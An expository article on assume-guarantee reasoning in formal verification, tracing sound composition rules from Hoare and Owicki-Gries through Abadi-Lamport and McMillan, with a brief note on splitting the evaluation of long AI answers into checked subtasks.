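# Assume-guarantee reasoning and contracts: checking a system part by part, from concurrent programs to recursive AI evaluation

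## Why systems are checked part by part

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system of interacting parts works correctly by checking each part alone, under stated assumptions about the others. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof, or a search through every possible case, to establish that a program or circuit does what its designers specified. Researchers devised the method for programs whose processes run at the same time, and others have since applied it to circuits, to contracts between the makers of engineered parts and, more recently, to AI agents. The method is attractive because checking a small part takes far less work than checking a large system. But separate checks establish something about the whole system only if there is a valid way to combine the results, and researchers took decades to work out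 which ways are valid.

### State explosion

Model checking is the standard automatic technique in formal verification. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property the system should have, and searches the system's states for a violation. A state is the value of every variable at one moment. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis won the Turing Award for founding the field of model checking. Their award lecture, *Model Checking*, describes the main obstacle, which is that *n* processes with *m* states each may have *m*ⁿ states between them. This is called state explosion.

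The number is so large because any state of one component may coincide with any state of another. Two components of 1,000 states each can form a million pairs, and ten can form 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states. Many of those combinations may never occur, but the model checker has to determine which ones do. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026) reports that these verification tools can now generate more than 10⁵ states a second. At that rate, 10³⁰ states would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, some twenty million times the age of the universe. Taken separately, the ten components have 10,000 states in total, which would take a tenth of a second. Memory runs out even sooner. The largest state spaces the tools can list explicitly have around 10¹⁰ states, so three components of 1,000 states each fit, but four may not.

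The raw count overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a model checker can store a set of states as a logical formula instead of listing them, and a short formula may cover a very large set. Emerson and colleagues report that this symbolic method handled more than 10²⁰ states in its early form and more than 10¹²⁰ after refinements, so 10³⁰ states are not necessarily too many. But the saving depends on regularity in the system. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers, the diagrams that the classic version of the method uses grow exponentially with *n*, however their variables are ordered.

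Other shortcuts also help only under certain conditions. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, discusses treating interchangeable components as one case. The saving is factorial in a network where every node connects to every other, but only linear in a ring, and there is none in a system without symmetry. *Constraint-Driven Modeling Enabling Dual Model Checking and Simulation for Discrete Event Systems* (2026) reports that model checking on basic computers becomes impractical for networks of more than 16 nodes. It recommends model checking for single components or portions of a network, and simulation for the rest.

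Testing cannot replace a search through every state because, as Lamport noted in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), processes that run at their own speeds can interleave their steps in an enormous number of orders. Three processes of ten steps each allow more than five trillion. A mathematical proof does not visit the states one by one, but it is long. Donaldson cites the operating-system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and a study of large verification projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. If that held exactly, replacing one statement with ten that are each a tenth as long would cut the total length of proof to a tenth.

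Donaldson says language models became much better at writing formal proofs in late 2025. An ordinary proof-checking program can verify these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. He is less sure that AI changes much for exhaustive search, because a clever model cannot make a system's state space smaller. The case for checking systems part by part therefore still stands.

### Components, behaviours and contracts

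A *component* is a part of a system that one checks on its own, such as the door controller in a lift. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including the motor, the call buttons and the passengers. Other components count as environment, so the door controller is also part of the motor's environment. A *behaviour* is one complete run of a system, written as a sequence of states, such as door open at the ground floor, door closed, then cabin moving. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every behaviour as infinite, repeating the last state for ever if a run stops. A *property* is a set of behaviours, and a system has the property if all of its behaviours are in that set.

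Researchers still use Lamport's division of properties into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, for example that the lift's door is never open while the cabin is moving. A *liveness property* states that something must happen, for example that the lift eventually comes to every floor where someone has called it. Alpern and Schneider gave both kinds formal definitions.

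- *P* is a safety property if every behaviour that violates *P* has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. Once the door has opened between floors, nothing the lift does later can undo it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies *P*. However long the passenger has waited, the lift may still come.

"The lift comes within three minutes" is a safety property, though it may look like a liveness property. If no lift has come after three minutes, the requirement has definitely failed. Many requirements combine the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

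Liveness failures are easy to miss because no finite log can prove that one has occurred. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* describes a fault in a protocol from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks. One side could resend the same data forever, with nothing new getting through, if an acknowledgement was lost at exactly the wrong moment while no traffic was flowing the other way. When told of this, Tanenbaum said it could not be important because nobody had noticed it in a decade of implementations. Later editions of the book do not contain the fault.

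Few components behave well in every environment. Capucci and Myers (2026) explain in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that checking a component alone requires assuming some conditions on its surroundings. A *contract* records those conditions as an *assumption*, which is what the component requires of its environment, and pairs it with a *guarantee*, which is what the component will do as long as the assumption is met. The load plate in a lift cabin is a contract of this sort. If the load stays under 630 kg, the cabin will stop level with the floor. If twenty people overload the cabin and it stops short, the lift has not violated its contract, because the guarantee applies only to loads under 630 kg.

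The last term, *sound*, describes proof rules, which allow a step from premises to a conclusion. A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For a lift that can carry 630 kg, "each passenger weighs less than 630 kg, so the lift can carry them all" is an unsound rule. Its conclusion is usually true, but nine passengers of 80 kg each weigh 720 kg together, which makes the premise true and the conclusion false. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) calls an unsound rule useless for verification. This seems right, because anyone using a rule that only usually works would still have to check the whole system.

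### From steps in sequence to components side by side

The simplest sound rule for components follows the pattern of an older rule for the steps of a single program. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation that is now usually written {*P*} *Q* {*R*} and called a Hoare triple. *Q* is a piece of program, and *P* and *R* are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if *P* is true before *Q* starts, and *Q* finishes, then *R* is true at the end. This is a safety property. Termination is a liveness property and needs a separate argument.

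Hoare gave a Rule of Composition for two steps in sequence: from {*P*} *Q*₁ {*R*₁} and {*R*₁} *Q*₂ {*R*}, infer {*P*} *Q*₁; *Q*₂ {*R*}. Suppose the first step sets *y* to *x* + 1 and the second sets *z* to 100 / *y*. If *x* is at least 0 beforehand, *y* is at least 1 after the first step. If *y* is at least 1, the division is safe and *z* is at most 100 after the second. So if *x* is at least 0 at the start, *z* is at most 100 at the end. The middle statement, "*y* is at least 1", is all that someone checking the second step needs to know about the first.

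This works because the middle statement only has to be true at the moment between the end of the first step and the start of the second. Components that run in parallel have no such moment. Hoare listed parallel execution among the features he had not covered. He thought these could be added without great difficulty if the programming language stayed simple, but parallel execution proved harder than he expected.

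The way round the missing moment is to let the statements describe whole behaviours instead of single moments. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, read {*f*} *M* {*g*} as follows: every behaviour of component *M* that satisfies *f* also satisfies *g*. This is a contract for *M*, with *f* as the assumption and *g* as the guarantee. Write *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ for two components running together, and "true" for an assumption that demands nothing. The non-circular rule then has two premises and a conclusion:

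- Premise 1: {true} *M*₁ {*h*}. The first component guarantees *h* in any environment.
- Premise 2: {*h*} *M*₂ {*g*}. The second component guarantees *g*, assuming *h*.
- Conclusion: {true} *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ {*g*}. Together they guarantee *g*.

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a cooling fan from a temperature sensor's readings. The sensor's circuitry caps every reading at 100. The controller sets the fan to 20 revolutions per minute for each unit of the reading, and the fan breaks above 2,000. Let *h* be "the reading is never above 100" and *g* be "the controller never sets the fan above 2,000". The first premise, that the sensor guarantees *h*, can be checked from the sensor alone. The second, that the controller guarantees *g* if *h* holds, can be checked from the controller alone, since 20 × 100 = 2,000. By the rule, the two together never overdrive the fan, and nobody has to examine their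 joint states to show this. The controller is safe only because the first premise rules out readings above 100. A reading of 130 would make it set the fan to 2,600.

Two lines show why the rule is sound:

1. Any behaviour of *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ is also a behaviour of *M*₁, so by premise 1 it satisfies *h*.
2. It is also a behaviour of *M*₂, and it satisfies *h*, so by premise 2 it satisfies *g*.

Both lines depend on a result that Namjoshi and Trefler prove for their definition of a component: the behaviours of the joint system are exactly those that both components allow. Whether this also holds for a physical installation depends on the wiring. If a noisy cable turns a reading of 98 into 130 on its way to the controller, the proof is still correct for the model, but the model leaves out the cable. The cable can be treated as a third component with its own contract, and the rule extends to a chain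 of any length in which each component assumes what the one before it guarantees. Namjoshi and Trefler also consider only combinations that can always take a next step. Without that restriction, two components that placed contradictory constraints on a shared variable might have no joint behaviours, and every guarantee would then hold trivially.

Somebody also has to supply *h*, which is an *auxiliary assertion*, a statement that is not part of the goal and is there only so that the separate proofs go through. A poor choice of *h* makes the proof fail even when the system is correct. With "never above 120", only the second premise fails, since the controller might then set the fan to 2,400. With "never above 50", only the first fails. A complete description of the sensor would always work as *h*, but the second check would then be about as large as a check of the whole system. Giannakopoulou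 and Păsăreanu therefore want an assumption much smaller than the component it describes, yet strong enough for its neighbour to rely on. In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis was fairly pessimistic about this. He said that working out the assumptions may take as much work as checking the whole system at once, and that in his view compositional methods had not met the field's initial expectations.

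The example is also convenient because the sensor's guarantee does not depend on the controller. If the sensor read correctly only while the fan kept it cool, each guarantee would depend on the other. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, shows with a very small counterexample that the circular rule for such cases is unsound unless some extra condition holds.

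Much the same question arises when someone has to judge a long answer from an AI system, such as a proof of two hundred steps or a change to a large program. If the answer is too long to judge reliably at once, it is natural to split the judgement into subtasks, and to split those again where they are still too big, producing a tree of evaluations. Whoever checks step 90 assumes step 40 is correct, perhaps in a slightly stronger form than the checker of step 40 approved. Approving every part amounts to approving the whole answer only if a sound rule connects the approvals, and such a rule needs its *h* written down. This is hard even in formal verification, where every statement is exact. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project, who report that the interfaces between proof subtasks are rarely small or stable.

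## How mutual assumptions became a sound argument, 1976 to 1995

The non-circular rule works only if some component keeps its guarantee whatever the others do. Programs whose processes share variables often have no such component, because any process may overwrite a value that another is about to use. The method that became standard in 1976 was to prove each process correct and then compare the finished proofs. Later methods included each process's assumptions about the others in its specification, which let people work separately but made the reasoning circular. Researchers did not establish in general when such circular reasoning is sound until the 1990s.

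### Proofs that must not interfere

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, extended Hoare's rules to processes that run in parallel. In their method, one first proves each process correct as if it ran alone, with a statement about the variables before every instruction and another at the end. One then shows that no instruction in any other process can make one of those statements false. If none can, the proofs are *interference-free*, and one may combine their results: from {*P*₁} *S*₁ {*Q*₁} and {*P*₂} *S*₂ {*Q*₂}, infer {*P*₁ and *P*₂} *S*₁ ∥ *S*₂ {*Q*₁ and *Q*₂}.

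One of their examples shows why the condition matters. A variable *x* starts at 0. Process A adds 1 to it and process B adds 2, each in one indivisible step. If A runs alone, *x* goes from 0 to 1, and if B runs alone, *x* goes from 0 to 2. Both proofs are correct, but joining them would show that *x* ends at 1 and also at 2. The trouble is that B's step falsifies the statement "*x* is 0" on which A's proof depends. The remedy is to weaken the statements so that they allow for the other process having already run. Before A, *x* is 0 or 2, and after A it is 1 or 3. Before B, *x* is 0 or 1, and after B it is 2 or 3. Four checks remain:

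| Statement that must stay true | Step by the other process | Only possible value of *x* before the step | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A: *x* is 0 or 2 | B adds 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After A: *x* is 1 or 3 | B adds 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Before B: *x* is 0 or 1 | A adds 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After B: *x* is 2 or 3 | A adds 1 | 2 | 3 |

All four succeed, so *x* ends at 1 or 3 and also at 2 or 3, which leaves only 3. The result depends on the steps being indivisible. If A could read 0, wait while B set *x* to 2, and then write 1, *x* would end at 1.

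Sometimes no statement about the program's own variables is enough. Suppose both processes add 1 to *x*. Before A runs, *x* may be 0 or 1, depending on whether B has run, and the same goes for B. But the check must then consider B taking its step when *x* is 1, which gives 2 and makes "*x* is 0 or 1" false. Allowing 2 as well fails in the same way, because B's step could then give 3. Owicki and Gries handle such cases by adding auxiliary variables to the program for the proof. One might record whether B has finished. These variables never affect what the program does, so they can be deleted afterwards.

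Checking statements in this way is far easier than tracing every order in which the steps could occur, but the number of checks still grows quickly. With *n* processes of *k* instructions each, every process has *k* + 1 statements, and each statement must remain true after any of the *k* instructions in each of the *n* − 1 other processes. That makes *n*(*n* − 1)*k*(*k* + 1) checks, which is 4 for the program above and 909,000 for ten processes of 100 instructions. Most are trivial because the instruction does not change any variable in the statement.

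A more serious difficulty is that the check requires every process's proof at once. Lamport later remarked that for about ten years hardly anyone understood that the method was a way of organising the proof of one global *invariant*, a statement about the whole program that stays true throughout its run. On that view, the separate proofs are parts of one large proof, and after a change to one process, any of them may need to be checked again.

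### Writing the others into the specification

Cliff Jones, a British computer scientist, thought leaving the test until last was unacceptable for people still designing a program, because it may expose a mistaken assumption on which much finished work already depends. *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (Jones, 1981) brought interference into the design process. The better-known statement of his method, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983), added two clauses to each process's specification. A *rely-condition* limits the changes that other processes may make to shared variables, and a *guarantee-condition* limits the changes that the process itself may make. Both relate an earlier state to a later one, so "*t* never rises" becomes *t*′ ≤ *t*, where *t*′ is the later value. The conditions must also hold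 when nothing changes and across several permitted changes in a row, because other processes may take any number of steps between two steps of the same process.

His main example is a search for the lowest position in a list whose entry passes some test. Several tasks share the work, and each examines its own set of positions. A shared variable *t* holds the lowest successful position found so far, and starts one above the length of the list. Each task has the same kind of specification:

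- It relies on the other tasks to leave its part of the list alone and never to raise *t*.
- It guarantees that whenever it changes *t*, it lowers *t* to a position whose entry passes the test.
- When it finishes, *t* is no higher than any successful position in its own set.

The tasks can coexist if each one's guarantee implies what the others rely on. The check is short here, because a task that only lowers *t* never raises it, and no task can change the list. When every task has finished, *t* is no higher than any successful position, and it is itself successful unless it still has its starting value, so it is the answer. This argument uses none of the code inside the tasks, and a programmer can write one task without seeing the others.

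The guarantee also rules out the easy mistake of comparing and then writing in two separate steps. Suppose the list has eight entries and only the fifth and eighth pass. The task for even positions reaches 8, reads *t* as 9 and decides to lower it. Before it writes, the task for odd positions sets *t* to 5. The even task then writes 8, and the answer is wrong, even though each task would be correct if it ran alone. Jones avoided the problem by giving *t* to a separate task that compares and writes without interruption. He acknowledged that the method did not yet handle deadlock, where processes wait for one another forever, and that he had applied it only to a narrow class of problems. More than thirty years later, in *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, Jones (2016) again described the 1976 method as "post facto" because its interference check comes last.

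Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy reached a similar idea in 1981 for processes that send messages instead of sharing variables. Jonsson and Tsay explain in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* that a component in this style must keep its guarantee up to the current state if its environment has met the assumption up to the previous state. This one-state lag is crucial because it allows a proof by induction. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) describe rules for safety properties that use induction on the number of messages sent. They handle liveness separately, with techniques like those used to show that a sequential program terminates. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) credit Misra and Chandy with the earliest composition theorem that they knew of that could handle circular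 assumptions.

In the mid-1980s, Amir Pnueli expressed these specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Grumberg and Long (1994) describe his notation as a triple of an assumption, a program and a guarantee, the same {*f*} *M* {*g*} used in the non-circular rule. His theorem for safety properties allowed circular reasoning. For liveness properties, he treated a contract as a plain implication, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", and could no longer use circular reasoning. Eugene Stark's 1985 method also used implications and required the user to avoid circularity.

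### Why the obvious rule fails

An implication is the natural reading of a contract, and it suggests a natural rule for two components that depend on each other:

- Premise 1: {*q*} *M*₁ {*p*}. The first component guarantees *p*, assuming *q*.
- Premise 2: {*p*} *M*₂ {*q*}. The second component guarantees *q*, assuming *p*.
- Conclusion: {true} *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ {*p* and *q*}. Together they guarantee both, with no assumption at all.

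The rule is unsound. Let *p* and *q* both be the statement "*x* is always 0", and let both components be unconstrained, so that either may set *x* to anything at any time. Each component guarantees *p* assuming *p*, because *p* implies itself, so both premises are true. But either component may set *x* to 5, so the conclusion is false. One could use the rule in the same way to "prove" any statement about any two components.

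This reasoning fails because an implication is true whenever its assumption is false. If *x* becomes 5, *p* and *q* are both false, so "if *q* then *p*" and "if *p* then *q*" both hold. Each promise applies only if the other is kept, so neither applies here.

Yet the tasks searching the list also depended on one another, and the reasoning about them seemed fine. Each task relied on the others not to raise *t*, and guaranteed that it would not raise *t* either. Any sound circular rule has to allow this argument and reject the one about the unconstrained components.

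### The first process to fail

Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two one-line processes. The variables *c* and *d* both start at 0. One process repeatedly sets *c* := *d*, and the other repeatedly sets *d* := *c*. Only the first process can change *c*, and only the second can change *d*.

For the property "always 0", each process makes a guarantee that assumes the other's. If *d* is always 0, the process that copies *d* into *c* only writes 0, so it guarantees that *c* is always 0. By the same reasoning, the other process guarantees that *d* is always 0 if *c* is. It is correct to conclude that both variables stay at 0, because the processes only copy 0 back and forth when they run together.

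Now take the property "eventually 1". If *d* eventually becomes 1 and stays 1 long enough for the other process to read it, then *c* eventually becomes 1 too, and the same holds with *c* and *d* exchanged. These promises have the same form as before, but the processes still only copy 0 back and forth, so neither variable ever becomes 1.

The "always 0" case can be proved by considering which process fails first. Suppose that at some moment *c* or *d* is no longer 0. Then there is an earliest such moment, and some process made the change. Until then the other variable had been 0, so that process broke its guarantee while its assumption still held. Its contract does not allow that, so there can be no such moment. The argument relies only on the contracts, so any two components that satisfy them will keep *c* and *d* at 0.

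The property "eventually 1" has no earliest point of failure. At every point in the run, *c* could still become 1 later, so no process has yet broken its promise. Only the infinite run as a whole can violate the property. Whether the circular argument works therefore depends on whether the promises are safety or liveness properties.

To turn the argument into a rule, Abadi and Lamport replace the implication with a stronger connective. Write *E* ▷⁺ *M* for the contract in which *M* holds at least one step longer than *E*. A behaviour satisfies it if two conditions hold:

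1. For every *n* ≥ 0, if *E* holds for the first *n* states, then *M* holds for the first *n* + 1 states.
2. If *E* holds for the whole behaviour, then so does *M*.

A property "holds for the first *n* states" if those states have some continuation that satisfies the property. By convention, every property holds for the first zero states. The argument can therefore start at *n* = 0, where *M* must hold in the first state whatever the environment does.

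With this definition, the argument becomes an ordinary induction. Let *M*₁ be "*c* is always 0" and *M*₂ be "*d* is always 0", and suppose a behaviour satisfies both *M*₂ ▷⁺ *M*₁ and *M*₁ ▷⁺ *M*₂.

1. Both guarantees hold for the first state.
2. If both hold for the first *n* states, then each process's assumption has held for *n* states, so each guarantee holds for *n* + 1.
3. Both therefore hold for every finite beginning of the behaviour. A broken safety property is always broken after finitely many states, so both hold for the whole behaviour.

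The extra step also covers the case where both variables change at once, because if both promises have held for *n* states, both must also hold in the next.

The unconstrained components are no longer a counterexample. A component that may set *x* to 5 in the first state does not satisfy *p* ▷⁺ *p*, so the premises are false and the rule does not apply. For "eventually 1", condition 1 rules nothing out, because any finite run of zeros can continue to a 1. That leaves only condition 2, which is the plain implication again. Step 3 also fails, because every finite beginning of the all-zero behaviour is compatible with "eventually 1" but the whole behaviour is not.

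Abadi and Lamport conclude that the same implementations satisfy *E* ▷⁺ *M* and "if *E* then *M*", even though the implication permits more behaviors. The implication would let a component break its guarantee at step 3 if its environment breaks the assumption at step 10, but a component could use this freedom only by predicting what its environment will do. The lag in *E* ▷⁺ *M* fits a process like *c* := *d*, which can only copy a value that *d* already had. It fits less well for circuits in which an output responds to an input at the same instant, and these needed separate treatment.

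### From a pair of processes to a theorem

Two years earlier Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications*, had stated the general pattern as a Composition Principle. A system consists of components 1 to *n*, where component *i* guarantees *Mᵢ* assuming *Eᵢ*. The aim is to show that the system guarantees *M* assuming *E*. The principle asks for three things:

1. If every component keeps its guarantee *Mᵢ*, the system satisfies *M*.
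2. If the system's environment satisfies *E* and every component keeps its guarantee, then every component's assumption *Eᵢ* holds.
3. Every component guarantees *Mᵢ* under its assumption *Eᵢ*.

The reasoning is circular because condition 2 derives the assumptions from the guarantees and condition 3 derives the guarantees from the assumptions. Hoare's rule for two steps in sequence is a special case, in which the assumption is what must be true when a step starts and the guarantee is what will be true when it ends. That rule doesn't look circular because the steps happen one after the other.

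The principle is not always valid, and the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it is. The most important is that the assumptions must be safety properties, though the guarantees may include liveness. The model must also record which component is responsible for each change, because otherwise an argument about which component failed first makes no sense. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with a clock that displays increasing values and waits for an acknowledgement after each one, and an "anti-clock" that sends acknowledgements and expects its environment to advance the time. An observer who saw only the sequence of values could not tell them apart, but they have opposite obligations. The 1993 paper labels every step with the agent that took it. The 1995 paper does this more simply, by assigning certain output variables to each component.

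The Composition Theorem of 1995 applies to components with contracts *Eᵢ* ▷⁺ *Mᵢ* and concludes that the whole system satisfies *E* ▷⁺ *M*. Its hypotheses refer to the *closure* of a property, which is the strongest safety property that it implies. Taking the closure removes whatever liveness a property contains. The closure of "*c* is always 0" is the same statement, while the closure of "*c* is eventually 1" allows every behaviour. In words, one has to prove that:

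- the closures of *E* and of all the components' guarantees together imply each component's assumption;
- *E* and the full guarantees together imply *M*;
- the closures of the guarantees still imply the closure of *M* for one more step after *E* first fails.

The first hypothesis removes the circularity by letting assumptions rest only on the safety content of other components' guarantees, which is the part for which the induction works. For *c* and *d* with "always 0", it requires that "*c* is always 0 and *d* is always 0" imply each process's assumption, which it obviously does. With "eventually 1", the closures allow every behavior, so they do not imply that *d* is eventually 1. The theorem therefore accepts only the first argument, which is the valid one. The last hypothesis gives the combined system the same one-step margin as its parts, so that it can serve as a component of a larger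 system.

A component whose progress depends on its environment can still have a contract. For example, a queue can keep delivering values only if the receiver keeps accepting them, which is a liveness assumption. The usual approach limits the assumption to safety ("the receiver follows the protocol") and moves the liveness condition into the guarantee ("if the receiver keeps accepting values, the queue keeps delivering them"). This does not support a circular proof in which each component's progress is derived from the other's. Rules for circular liveness arguments came later.

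Each of the three hypotheses is an ordinary statement about a complete system in which every component is represented by its guarantee, so applying the theorem requires only the techniques for proving that one specification implies another. Applying it can also expose assumptions that are easy to overlook. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues, each with room for *N* values, and want to show that they behave like one queue with room for 2*N* + 1, where the channel between them provides the extra place. In a model where only one component acts at a time, this does not follow from the two queues' specifications alone. Each specification does not constrain the far end of the other queue, so together they allow one queue to accept a value in the same step as the other sends one, which the large queue's specification forbids. The proof works only with the added assumption that different components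 never change their outputs in the same step.

### What an assumption buys

The same paper contains a theorem for the opposite task, implementing the parts of an already complete design separately. Its example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which start at 233,344 and 233,577,899. One process repeatedly checks whether *a* > *b* and, if so, subtracts *b* from *a*. The other checks whether *b* > *a* and, if so, subtracts *a* from *b*. Eventually both variables equal the greatest common divisor, which here is 1.

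As written, each process reads both variables and updates one of them in a single indivisible action, which real hardware may not support. A more realistic version of the *a* process first copies *b* into a private variable, then subtracts the copy from *a* if *a* is greater than the copy. The *b* process changes in the same way. The question is whether the realistic program still does what the original did.

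The realistic *a* process does not implement the original when checked alone. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 6. The process copies 6, and then its environment changes *b* to 3. The process subtracts the old value and leaves *a* at 4, whereas the original could only have subtracted the current value, leaving 7. The process is correct under the assumption that *b* does not change while *a* is greater than *b*. The *b* process likewise needs the assumption that *a* does not change while *b* is greater than *a*.

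The proof then has three parts. First, the realistic *a* process, with its assumption, implements the original *a* process. Second, the realistic *b* process, with its own assumption, implements the original *b* process. Third, the two original processes together satisfy both assumptions, because the original *b* process changes *b* only when *b* is greater than *a*, and the original *a* process changes *a* only when *a* is greater than *b*.

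The assumption is one short sentence about when *b* may change, so anyone checking the *a* process can ignore how the *b* process computes its new value, what it keeps in its private copy, and where it is in its loop. The last part of the proof uses the original, simple processes, so nobody has to examine the two realistic ones running together, which is the large check the method is meant to avoid.

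Using the simple processes in this way is circular, because the realistic *b* process behaves like the original only if the *a* process does, and vice versa. Abadi and Lamport therefore add a hypothesis like the one-step margin. If a component's assumption fails, the component must continue to implement its specification for at least one more step. This holds here because no single step of the program changes both *a* and *b*. Such conditions make a circular rule sound, but Namjoshi and Trefler later showed that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true properties.

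### When splitting a proof is worth the trouble

Lamport, who co-authored the theorem, raised the best-known objection to this approach. *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (Lamport, 1998) argues that splitting a proof along component boundaries seldom helps a person writing it by hand.

Lamport compares the split proof with a direct one. Every step of a two-process system is a step of one process or the other, so a direct proof that an invariant survives every step considers the two cases in turn. Splitting the system into two specifications replaces "one process or the other takes a step" with "both processes obey their specifications", but the proof still has to cover the same cases, in a different order. Even if everything goes well, Lamport says, the split proof ends up with exactly the steps of the direct one. It also takes extra work, because somebody has to invent the assumptions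 and verify the theorem's hypotheses, and liveness may bring further complications.

He had a similar complaint about the 1976 interference check. Each check uses only the two statements involved and ignores everything else known about the program, so some sets of statements that do form an invariant fail the check, and one has to rewrite them in a more complicated form.

Lamport also doubted that any method of this kind could make proofs about large systems manageable. In his experience, the length of a proof is proportional to the length of the system's description times the length of the invariant. The invariant grows in proportion to the description, so the proof grows with the square of the description's length. He compared an algorithm described in 50 lines with a protocol for a new computer's memory described in 1,900. The protocol's description is 38 times as long, and he expected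 its proof to be about 1,500 times as long. A clever abstraction might shorten the proof by a factor of five.

Someone writing a direct proof can also break it into lemmas, and the best places to break it may not be the boundaries between components, so the square law is not necessarily an argument for splitting a proof by component. This is hard to dispute as a point about the length of finished proofs. It is less convincing as an answer to Jones, who wanted to know whether a team can finish one part without discovering later that another part has undermined it, because the number of steps in the final proof does not measure that.

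Lamport accepts the extra work in two situations. One is when a computer does most of the checking. If the components are small enough for a model checker but the whole system is not, spending time on assumptions avoids a search that the machine could not complete. His example is a multiplier that he verified with Robert Kurshan, in which four multipliers of one width form a multiplier of twice that width. The decomposition theorem extends the proof from each width to the next, and a model checker does part of the remaining work. This is a large exception, because state explosion is the main reason for checking components separately.

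The other situation is a component intended for several different systems. Its designer does not know what the environment will be, so there is no complete system to reason about, and the specification has to state the assumption. Lamport agreed that compositional reasoning is unavoidable here, but he saw little demand for it. Engineers in 1997 rarely wrote formal specifications, and he thought it unlikely that reasoning about such components would become a practical concern within 15 years. In 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples, which gave him little reason to think otherwise.

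## Circular proofs in hardware verification, 1996 to 2001

Lamport made an exception for proofs in which a computer does most of the checking, and chips are the clearest case. But a one-step lag is not enough for circuits, because a logic gate responds to its inputs within the same clock step. A guarantee about its output may therefore need an assumption about its input at that step. In the late 1990s, researchers found two ways to allow such assumptions without allowing false proofs. Ken McMillan, at Cadence Berkeley Labs, put the properties in an order. Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger restricted which component may set which variable.

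### McMillan's rule

*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) builds on a relation between two properties, now called "*q* constrains *p*" and written *q* ▷ *p*. It means that at every step, *p* holds if *q* held at all earlier steps. The first step has no earlier steps, so *p* must hold there regardless of *q*. If *q* is "true", *q* ▷ *p* means that *p* holds at every step.

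This has the same lag as Abadi and Lamport's *E* ▷⁺ *M*, but *p* and *q* are claims evaluated again at each step, while *E* and *M* describe a whole behaviour. The difference hardly matters for a claim like "*c* is 0", but it matters a great deal for liveness.

Suppose a system should satisfy several properties at every step. The user first fixes an order among them. The order must be *well-founded*, which for a finite list means that no property comes before itself, either directly or through a chain of others. For each property *p*, the user then chooses two sets of assumptions:

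- Δ contains the properties that the proof of *p* assumes at all earlier steps. Any property may go in, including *p* itself.
- Θ contains the properties that the proof assumes at the current step. Only properties that come before *p* in the order may go in.

The check for *p* is Δ ▷ (if Θ then *p*). This means that if everything in Δ has held at all earlier steps and everything in Θ holds now, then *p* holds now. A model checker can usually run this check on the component responsible for *p* and perhaps one or two neighbouring components. If the check succeeds for every property, all the properties hold at every step of the whole system.

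Namjoshi and Trefler give a short proof that the rule is sound. Suppose every check succeeds, but some behaviour of the whole system breaks one of the properties.

1. Let *k* be the first step at which any property is false. Every property holds at all steps before *k*.
2. Several properties may be false at step *k*. Let *p* be the one that comes lowest in the order, or any of the lowest if there is a tie.
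3. By line 1, everything in *p*'s Δ held at all earlier steps. Everything in its Θ comes before *p* in the order, so by line 2 it holds at step *k*.
4. The check for *p* succeeded, so *p* holds at step *k*. This contradicts line 2.

The order matters in line 2. Suppose two wires, *x* and *y*, are joined so that they carry the same value at every step. Let *p* be "*x* is 0" and *q* be "*y* is 0". If either property holds at a step, so does the other, so two checks that each assumed the other property at the current step would succeed. But both wires could still carry 1 at step 7. Both properties would then be false at that step, and neither would be the lowest, because each would have to come before the other. McMillan's rule forbids this pair of assumptions.

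With a delay added, *y* starts at 0 and afterwards takes the value *x* had one step earlier. The proof of *q* now needs *p* only at earlier steps, while the proof of *p* still needs *q* at the current step. An order with *q* before *p* allows this. The conclusion is true because *y* starts at 0, so *x* is 0, so *y* is 0 at the next step, and so on.

This condition is easy to get wrong. The theorem printed in McMillan's paper swaps the two sets in its side condition and, read literally, would permit the false proof about the undelayed wires. The surrounding text and later restatements describe the rule correctly.

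### Instructions that wait for one another

McMillan's example is a processor that uses Tomasulo's algorithm, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs, or *operands*, are ready instead of in program order. Each instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station. If an operand is not ready, the station stores the tag of the station whose instruction will produce it. Each result returns on a shared bus with the tag of the station it came from, and any station waiting for that tag copies the value. Once a station has all its operands, it sends the instruction to an execution unit. When the result returns, the station is free for another instruction.

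Suppose station A holds a multiplication and station B holds an addition that needs the product, so B waits for A. Once the multiplication finishes, A may receive a new instruction that needs B's sum, and then A waits for B. Because each station can wait for the other at different times, one cannot first prove that A always finishes and then use this to prove the same for B.

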